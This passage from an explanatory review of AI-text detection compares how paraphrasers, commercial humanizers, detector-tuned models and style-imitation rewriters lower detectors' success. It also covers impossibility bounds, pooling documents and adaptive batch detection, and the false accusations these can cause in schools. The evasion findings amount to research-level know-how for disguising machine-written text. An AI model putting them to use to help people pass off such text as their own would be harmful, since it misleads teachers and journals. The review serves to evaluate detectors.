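Training explains more of the results. RADAR is a classifier whose developers trained it against a paraphraser, so it learned from paraphrased text. The classifiers in *Detecting the Machine* were trained on ChatGPT's answers, and a light rewrite by another chat model may have added more of the patterns they had learned to detect. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT have no such training. They were also weak in PADBen before any paraphrasing, probably because the items were single sentences.

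The choice of paraphraser also matters. Binoculars' AUROC rose when DIPPER reworded the text, but its F1 fell by a quarter with GPTinf, a product sold for evading detection. Shill and Nandi mention a more extreme case, in which a paraphraser that Ranganath and Ramesh trained against detectors cut the average detection rate to 0.1% at a false positive rate of 1%. Shill and Nandi think ordinary paraphrasing no longer works against most detectors, while paraphrasers built to evade detection still do. That seems right for the detectors they tested, though their texts came from generators of 2024 and earlier. The choice of generator mattered even more than rewording. Binoculars had an AUROC of 1.000 on ChatGPT's text but 0.430 on sampled text from MPT, an older open model.

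### A higher AUROC with fewer texts caught

Much of the remaining conflict between results comes from the choice of measure. Paraphrasing with DIPPER raised the AUROC of five of the nine detectors Shill and Nandi tested, yet all nine caught fewer AI texts at the threshold for a 1% false positive rate.

An invented example shows how paraphrasing can raise AUROC while lowering the detection rate. Suppose human texts score evenly between 0 and 10, and the detector flags anything above 10. Of ten AI texts, seven score 12 and three score 1. The detection rate is 70%, and AUROC is 0.73 because the three low-scoring texts score higher than only a tenth of the human texts. A paraphraser then makes the AI texts more alike, so that six score 11 and four score 8. AUROC rises to 0.92 because even the low-scoring texts now score higher than most human texts. But only six texts exceed the threshold, so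 the detection rate falls to 60%, and a school that acts on flags would catch fewer AI texts despite the higher AUROC.

RADAR's steady AUROC in PADBen has the same problem. At a false positive rate of 1%, RADAR caught about 6% of the single sentences both before and after paraphrasing, so it was of little practical use on texts that short.

Shill and Nandi also paraphrased the human texts, which most studies leave unchanged. At the threshold that flagged 1% of unaltered human writing, Binoculars flagged 14% of paraphrased human writing and one version of Fast-DetectGPT flagged 20%. When they compared paraphrased AI text with paraphrased human text, Binoculars' AUROC was 0.81, lower than the 0.854 it had without paraphrasing. None of the apparent gains remained in this comparison. PADBen reports similar results. RADAR separated paraphrased human sentences from paraphrased AI sentences with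 an AUROC of only 0.63, and the other detectors were close to chance. In the eight-round test by Mansouri and colleagues, the ordinary detectors also ended up at chance once a machine had reworded everything.

So these detectors often detect that a model produced the final wording, but no longer indicate who wrote the original. Whether a flag on a paraphrased human essay counts as an error depends on the rule the school is enforcing.

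Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, offer a different explanation for why rewriting can backfire. They asked the open model Mistral-7B three times over to make machine text sound more human, and the verbs became more varied. The ratio of distinct verbs to all verbs rose from 0.77 to 0.92, further from the human figure of 0.57. But the rewritten texts contained only 18 verbs on average, down from 50, and this ratio rises as a text gets shorter, so length could account for much of the change.

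The paper describes the rewritten text as easier to detect, but its RoBERTa classifier's mean score fell from 0.9999 to 0.9491, and the classifier missed 5% of the texts. Detecting the other 95% is not much of a success, because at its default threshold the classifier also flagged 76.3% of human-written research abstracts. Raising the threshold to 0.9999 removed those false positives but cut the detection rate to 1.2%. The paper also reports an AUROC of 1.000 on research abstracts, which would mean that some threshold separates the two classes almost perfectly. These figures are hard to reconcile, but the default threshold was clearly unusable for academic prose.

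### Recovering the original, or ignoring the wording

One way to counter paraphrasing is to try to reverse it. In *Mitigating Paraphrase Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors via Paraphrase Inversion*, Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025) had language models paraphrase a large set of texts, then trained Mistral-7B to recover the originals from the paraphrases. This is possible because models have consistent biases when they paraphrase, which makes their changes partly predictable.

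The full system first uses a classifier to identify paraphrased texts and leaves other texts unchanged. For each paraphrased text, the inversion model produces several reconstructions. The system keeps the one whose style is furthest from the paraphrase and passes it to an ordinary detector. For example, the paraphrase of a sentence about brain scans scored 14 out of 100 on a measure of phrases shared with the original, and the reconstruction scored 57.

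The test counted paraphrased human text as human, which makes detection harder. Binoculars' AUROC rose from 0.77 to 0.89 on Reddit comments and from 0.92 to 0.98 on scientific text. Across seven detectors and three kinds of text, AUROC rose by about 0.12 on average, a relative gain of 22%. A version that needs less computation spots paraphrases by how much the inversion model changes them. It did worse on scientific text, where Binoculars' AUROC fell to 0.86.

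Training on matched pairs seems essential. Shill and Nandi tried simply paraphrasing every text five more times before scoring it, hoping that an evader could not control the result. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC on unaltered text dropped from 0.95 to 0.81, because the new paraphrases overwrote what was left of the original signal.

IdeaLens, the 2026 system by Rajendhran and colleagues, judges a text by its ideas instead of its wording, so a paraphrase that keeps the ideas should leave the result mostly unchanged. However, this tests who came up with the ideas rather than who wrote the text. A person who thought of an argument and had a chatbot write it up should pass, while one who retold a chatbot's argument in their own words should not.

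### Commercial detectors, humanizers and the cost of missed texts

Schools mostly use commercial detectors, which people can try to evade with commercial humanizers. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, ran passages by four commercial models through the humanizer StealthGPT and measured the share each detector missed. The passages covered six genres, from restaurant reviews to novels. Depending on genre and model, Pangram missed 0–5%, OriginalityAI 2–21% and GPTZero 26–77%. Before humanizing, GPTZero had missed at most 7%.

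These figures somewhat overstate how well all the detectors perform, because Jabarian and Imas chose the best threshold for each detector and genre using the same passages they tested on. They also tried only one humanizer, with its default settings, and they expect the results to change as companies update their detectors and humanizers. Still, the humanizer barely affected one product and made another far less useful, so "commercial detectors" is not a useful category here.

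Humanizing also made the text less faithful to the original. When StealthGPT rewrote a passage about a bill that failed in the North Dakota Senate, it attributed the failure partly to "a recent court loss", which the original did not mention. A teacher who knows the subject might catch such a text even if a detector misses it.

Missed texts also make the remaining flags less trustworthy. If a detector with a false positive rate of 1% checks 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by AI, it wrongly flags 9 of the 900 human essays. At a detection rate of 90%, it also flags 90 AI essays, so 90 of 99 flags, or 91%, are right. If humanizers push the detection rate down to 30%, it flags 30 AI essays and misses 70. It still flags the same 9 human essays, so only 77% of flags are right, and almost a quarter of the accused students are innocent.

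The false positive rate may not stay at 1% either. Suppose 100 of the 900 honest students ran their own drafts through a paraphraser, and the detector flagged 14% of those, as Binoculars did in Shill and Nandi's test. It would flag 14 of those students and, at the 1% rate, 8 of the other 800. With 30 AI essays caught, 22 of the 52 flagged essays would be by students who had written their own drafts.

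## Imitating a human style, and judging many documents together

Some detectors use a neural network that learns what distinguishes one writer from another, instead of counting a fixed list of features. Researchers have tested these detectors against paraphrasing and style transfer. The detectors withstand ordinary rewording well, but imitating a specific person's style can defeat them if only one short text is available.

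### Learned style representations

A style representation is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text. Texts in similar styles get similar lists. The network is usually trained on a large collection of texts grouped by author, such as Reddit comments. Training makes the lists more similar for texts by the same person and less similar for texts by different people. Since one person may write about both football and tax, the network has to learn writing habits that carry over between topics.

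StyleDetect, a detector from 2024, uses such a network to recognise AI text from a few known examples. It computes a style representation for each example and averages these representations. It then scores a new text by how close its representation is to the average. Five examples can be enough, and nobody has to choose which features to count.

### Tuning a model against a detector

In *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews tried several kinds of evasion on AI-written Reddit comments. They gave StyleDetect 100 examples of the original models' output, from before any attempt at evasion. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, which rely on token probabilities, received no examples. To control for this difference, the researchers added a detector that used the same 100 examples but compared meaning instead of style. The table below gives the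 AUROCs. Its first three rows cover a different set of models from its last five.

| Treatment of the AI text | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars | Meaning control | StyleDetect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| Model tuned against Fast-DetectGPT | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Model tuned against StyleDetect | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| None | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
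| Paraphrase by GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Paraphrase by DIPPER | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o-mini asked to copy a person's style | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Style transfer by TinyStyler | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.87 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score human comments as more machine-like than AI ones. Someone who knew this could reverse the scores and turn an AUROC of 0.35 into 0.65, but someone who didn't would do better by guessing at random.

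Tuning a model to evade Fast-DetectGPT also made Binoculars ineffective, which uses similar signals, but it barely affected StyleDetect. Even tuning against StyleDetect itself hardly helped. The researchers attribute this to people having no common style for a model to move towards, so a model that avoids sounding like a machine still doesn't sound like any particular person. Asking GPT-4o-mini to copy someone's style didn't work either. TinyStyler, a small model built for style transfer, lowered StyleDetect's AUROC the most, but made the text easier for the other two detectors to catch.

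The meaning control did much worse than StyleDetect, so having 100 examples does not explain the result. StyleDetect still had an unusual advantage, because its examples came from the models it had to detect. The researchers report that it also performed well with examples from other models, which is closer to a teacher's situation.

### Learning style without author labels

Style can be learned without author labels. Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2026), in *Unsupervised Style Representation Learning for AI-Text Detection via Paraphrase Inversion*, define style as whatever a paraphrase changes. For example, a model might paraphrase "bridge is shut AGAIN!!" as "The bridge has closed once more." A second model then has to restore the original from the paraphrase and two representations of the original, one from a fixed network that captures meaning and one from the style network being trained.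 Since the paraphrase and the fixed network already supply the meaning, the style network helps most by encoding the capitals, the missing article and the exclamation marks.

The researchers trained this network on Reddit and tested it on other kinds of text. They measured its performance with a version of AUROC that counts only thresholds with a false positive rate of at most 1%. With five examples from the target model, the network scored 0.96, while the best representation trained on author labels scored 0.89. With one example, the network scored 0.69, the same as Binoculars.

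Paraphrasing with DIPPER lowered the detector's scores, but adding paraphrased AI texts to its examples recovered most of the loss. The detector then compared each new text with both the original and the paraphrased examples and used the closer match. Its score stayed above 0.90 even when DIPPER had reworded most of the test texts. The added examples were also made with DIPPER, at the same light setting, so the defence may not work against an unfamiliar paraphraser.

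These networks' measurements of style also depend heavily on content. In one benchmark, a network has to match a sentence with another in the same style on a different subject, rather than with a paraphrase in a different style. The network trained without labels scored 25 out of 100, and LUAR, a widely used network trained on author labels, scored 5. Both therefore matched sentences by content far more often than by style.

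### Imitating one person

*Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* reports that StyleDetect resisted existing evasion methods, then introduces a rewriter that imitates a specific person's style while also avoiding detection. The paper tests it on Reddit comments, Amazon reviews and blog posts against nine detectors, three of them based on style. Given only one text, every detector performed close to chance.

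The rewritten texts were more informal and less predictable. In one example, perplexity rose from 19 to 139. A polished blender review gained extra exclamation marks and misspellings such as "consistancy". The rewrites mostly kept the original meaning, with an average similarity of 0.85, where 1 means identical.

Imitation also works against Pangram, a commercial detector. Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, cite a 2025 study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, who tuned models to match the style of a specific author. Pangram caught only 3% of the resulting text. In Jabarian and Imas's test of an ordinary humanizer, it caught at least 95%. The two tests used different texts and versions of Pangram, but the gap is far too large to treat a detector's success against one humanizer as evidence that it can detect imitation.

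### The argument that detection is impossible

These failures concern particular detectors, and a better one might succeed. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) argue in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* that there is a limit to how well any detector can perform, and that this limit falls as AI text becomes more like human text.

They treat human writing and AI writing as two probability distributions over all possible texts. The total variation distance d is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same set of texts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no texts in common. Suppose 40% of human essays and 50% of AI essays are formal, and the two sources are otherwise indistinguishable. Then d is 0.1, and the best a detector can do is flag formal essays as AI-written.

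A theorem then limits every possible detector. Since a detector flags some set of texts, its detection rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most d. With d = 0.1 and a false positive rate of 1%, it can catch at most 11% of AI texts. Applying this limit at every threshold and calculating the area under the curve gives

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + d − d²/2

The ceiling on AUROC is 0.595 for d = 0.1 and 0.875 for d = 0.5. To catch 90% of AI texts at a false positive rate of 1%, a detector needs a distance d of at least 0.89. Sometimes no detector can reach the ceiling. In the formal essays example, the best AUROC is 0.55.

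The remaining premise is that d shrinks as models improve. Unlike the theorem, this is an empirical claim, and the evidence for it is weak. Sadasivan and his co-authors compared four sizes of GPT-2 and found smaller distances for larger models. To make the calculation manageable, they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and looked only at which group each token belonged to. This discards most of what a detector could use, so the distance between the actual texts could be large even when the measured distance is small.

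The theorem also works in reverse, so successful detection sets a minimum for d. StyleDetect's AUROC of 0.96 on the models tuned against Fast-DetectGPT requires d to be at least 0.72. Those models had reversed the ranking of two detectors, but their text was still very different from human writing. Ren and colleagues found that Pangram had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on human and AI text) of 98% on ordinary AI-written research abstracts. The highest possible balanced accuracy is (1 + d)/2, so d must be at least about 0.96 for those abstracts.

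The premise is more plausible for imitation, where the model has a specific human style to copy. But the distance between AI and human text also depends on whose writing counts as human. Schnell (2026) points out in *Who Wrote This?* that a schoolchild in an exam, a novelist and a scientist writing in a second language are not samples from one stable source. AI text that is unlike most people's writing can still closely resemble that of a student suspected of using AI.

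Watermarks are an exception to the premise. Even if AI text reads exactly like human text, a watermark can keep the distance between the two large for anyone with the key, at least until rewriting removes the watermark.

### Pooling documents

A weak signal in one text can become strong over many. In the example above, a person would write about 40 formal essays in every 100 and an AI about 50, so a large enough collection would reveal the source. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, turned this idea into a reply to the impossibility argument. Their proof gives the following number of texts, n, for a desired AUROC, where log is the natural logarithm:

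n ≥ (1/d²) × log(2/(1 − AUROC))

For an AUROC of 0.95, this gives about 369 texts at d = 0.1 and 15 at d = 0.5. This reply is compatible with the limit on a single text because pooling texts gives the detector more evidence. Evasion that reduces d increases the number of texts needed, and halving d quadruples it.

The exact numbers depend on the proof's assumption that the best detector reaches the AUROC ceiling, which the formal essays show is not always true. Without that assumption, the same reasoning needs about 600 texts at d = 0.1 and 24 at d = 0.5 to guarantee an AUROC of 0.95. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, since counting formal essays would reach 0.95 with about 130 texts. The formula is therefore best read as a guide to how quickly the required number of texts grows.

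Its other assumptions matter more to a school. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) points out that the reply assumes that the human and AI distributions are known and that the texts are independent samples. Chakraborty and colleagues count sentences as samples, but sentences in one essay share a topic and an author. Their second theorem allows dependent samples but requires more of them. All the texts must also come from the same source, so the theorem doesn't cover a student who uses AI for two essays out of fifteen.

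*Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* supports the general idea with its tests of the imitation rewriter. The researchers averaged each detector's scores over several texts and reported the detector that did best. Five texts were enough to reveal the rewriting on blogs, but it took more than 50 on Reddit. The researchers attribute the difference to the rewriter's training on Reddit comments, which are less formal than blogs. The texts were short, so five blog passages came to about 520 tokens and 50 Reddit comments to about 2,900.

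These results probably overstate how well pooling would work for a single suspect. The human test set had only one text per author, so different people's quirks tended to cancel out within a batch, which wouldn't happen if one person had written every text. Suppose an honest student's essays score slightly above the threshold on average, so that the detector flags 60% of them. If the scores vary independently around that average in a bell curve, the mean score of 20 essays would exceed the threshold 87% of the time, so pooling more essays would make a false accusation more likely.

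Comparing the new essays with supervised work by the same student would avoid this error. The researchers recommend judging several documents together, and note that schools often have a student's earlier essays. But the student can give those same essays to an imitation tool, and a student's writing changes as they learn.

### Adapting to a batch of texts

The detector from Ren and colleagues instead examines a batch of texts by many writers, such as all the submissions to a journal, and looks for AI texts that resemble one another. They mention two professors who asked students to admit to using AI without permission. An unusual number of the replies contained the phrase "sincerely apologize", which suggested that students had used AI for the apologies too, though the phrase would prove nothing in a single email.

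The detector starts with texts known to be human and an unlabelled batch that may contain both human and AI texts. It trains a classifier to accept the known human texts while accepting as little of the batch as possible. Human texts in the batch resemble the known ones, so the classifier still accepts them. If the AI texts have something else in common, it learns to reject them without labelled examples. When the method of imitating human style changes, the detector can retrain on the new batch.

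The researchers tested this on abstracts of scientific papers that a model had rewritten to evade Pangram. Pangram's detection rate was 96.0% on ordinary AI abstracts and 27.0% on the disguised ones, with a verdict of "AI-assisted" counted as half a detection. The adaptive detector caught 93.3% of the disguised text. The researchers then repeatedly retrained an ordinary classifier on the disguised texts and disguised more texts to evade it. By the final round, the retrained classifier caught 49.2% of AI text and the adaptive detector caught 99%.

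Pangram and the adaptive detector each had an advantage in this comparison. Pangram classified whole abstracts, which is easier than classifying single sentences, as the adaptive detector did. But the adaptive detector specialised in scientific abstracts and had unlabelled examples of text disguised in the same way as the test text.

False positives are a more serious problem. In the MIT News article *Helping AI text detectors keep up with changing conditions*, Zewe (2026) describes the 93% as accuracy, but it is a detection rate and leaves out errors on human text. In the final round, the adaptive detector's balanced accuracy was 94.4%, which implies it wrongly flagged about 10% of human sentences. Pangram's balanced accuracy of 63.5% on the disguised abstracts implies almost no false positives. The adaptive detector could help a journal estimate how common AI text is, but its flags on individual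 sentences would be a poor basis for accusing anyone.

### New models and changing human writing

A detector can also fail when nobody is trying to evade it. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and Ren and colleagues found that Pangram labelled only 34% of the model's abstracts as AI-written or AI-assisted, although it had caught nearly all abstracts by older models. Pangram itself reported a detection rate of 99.5% for GPT-5.4. Ren and colleagues suggest that their shorter texts or different prompts might explain the difference. A new version of Pangram released in May did much better on their abstracts.

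Their own classifiers had the same problem. One trained on abstracts from Llama 3.3 70B caught only 55% of abstracts from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The adaptive detector did about as well on an unfamiliar model as an ordinary classifier trained on that model, as long as the unlabelled batch included some of the unfamiliar model's output.

Human writing also changes, and this is harder to correct for. Detector companies can generate labelled text from a new model, but they cannot assume that a recent web page is human-written. To measure the effect without including AI-written text by mistake, the researchers trained classifiers on abstracts from 2010 and tested them on abstracts up to 2020, before ChatGPT. The share of human sentences that an ordinary classifier wrongly flagged rose from 14% to 27%. A widely used method for estimating the AI-written share of a collection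 gave 2.3% for 2010 and 15.1% for 2020, when the true figure was close to zero.

For this test, Ren and colleagues reversed the adaptive method, starting from known AI text and an unlabelled batch of recent writing. The reversed version's false positive rate stayed at about 10% throughout the decade, but it caught less AI text than the version that starts from human examples. When they trained on 2020 text and applied the methods to 2025 abstracts, their ordinary classifiers estimated an increase in AI use more than three times as large as the adaptive method's estimate. Pangram's estimate was close to the adaptive method's, so extensive commercial training may have limited the effect so far.

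The adaptive method cannot help a teacher check a single essay, because it needs a batch in which the AI texts share a pattern. The disguised abstracts in each round came from the same rewriting instructions, which made a shared pattern likely. If each student had a chatbot imitate their own earlier essays, the AI texts would have less in common and the method would probably lose much of its advantage.
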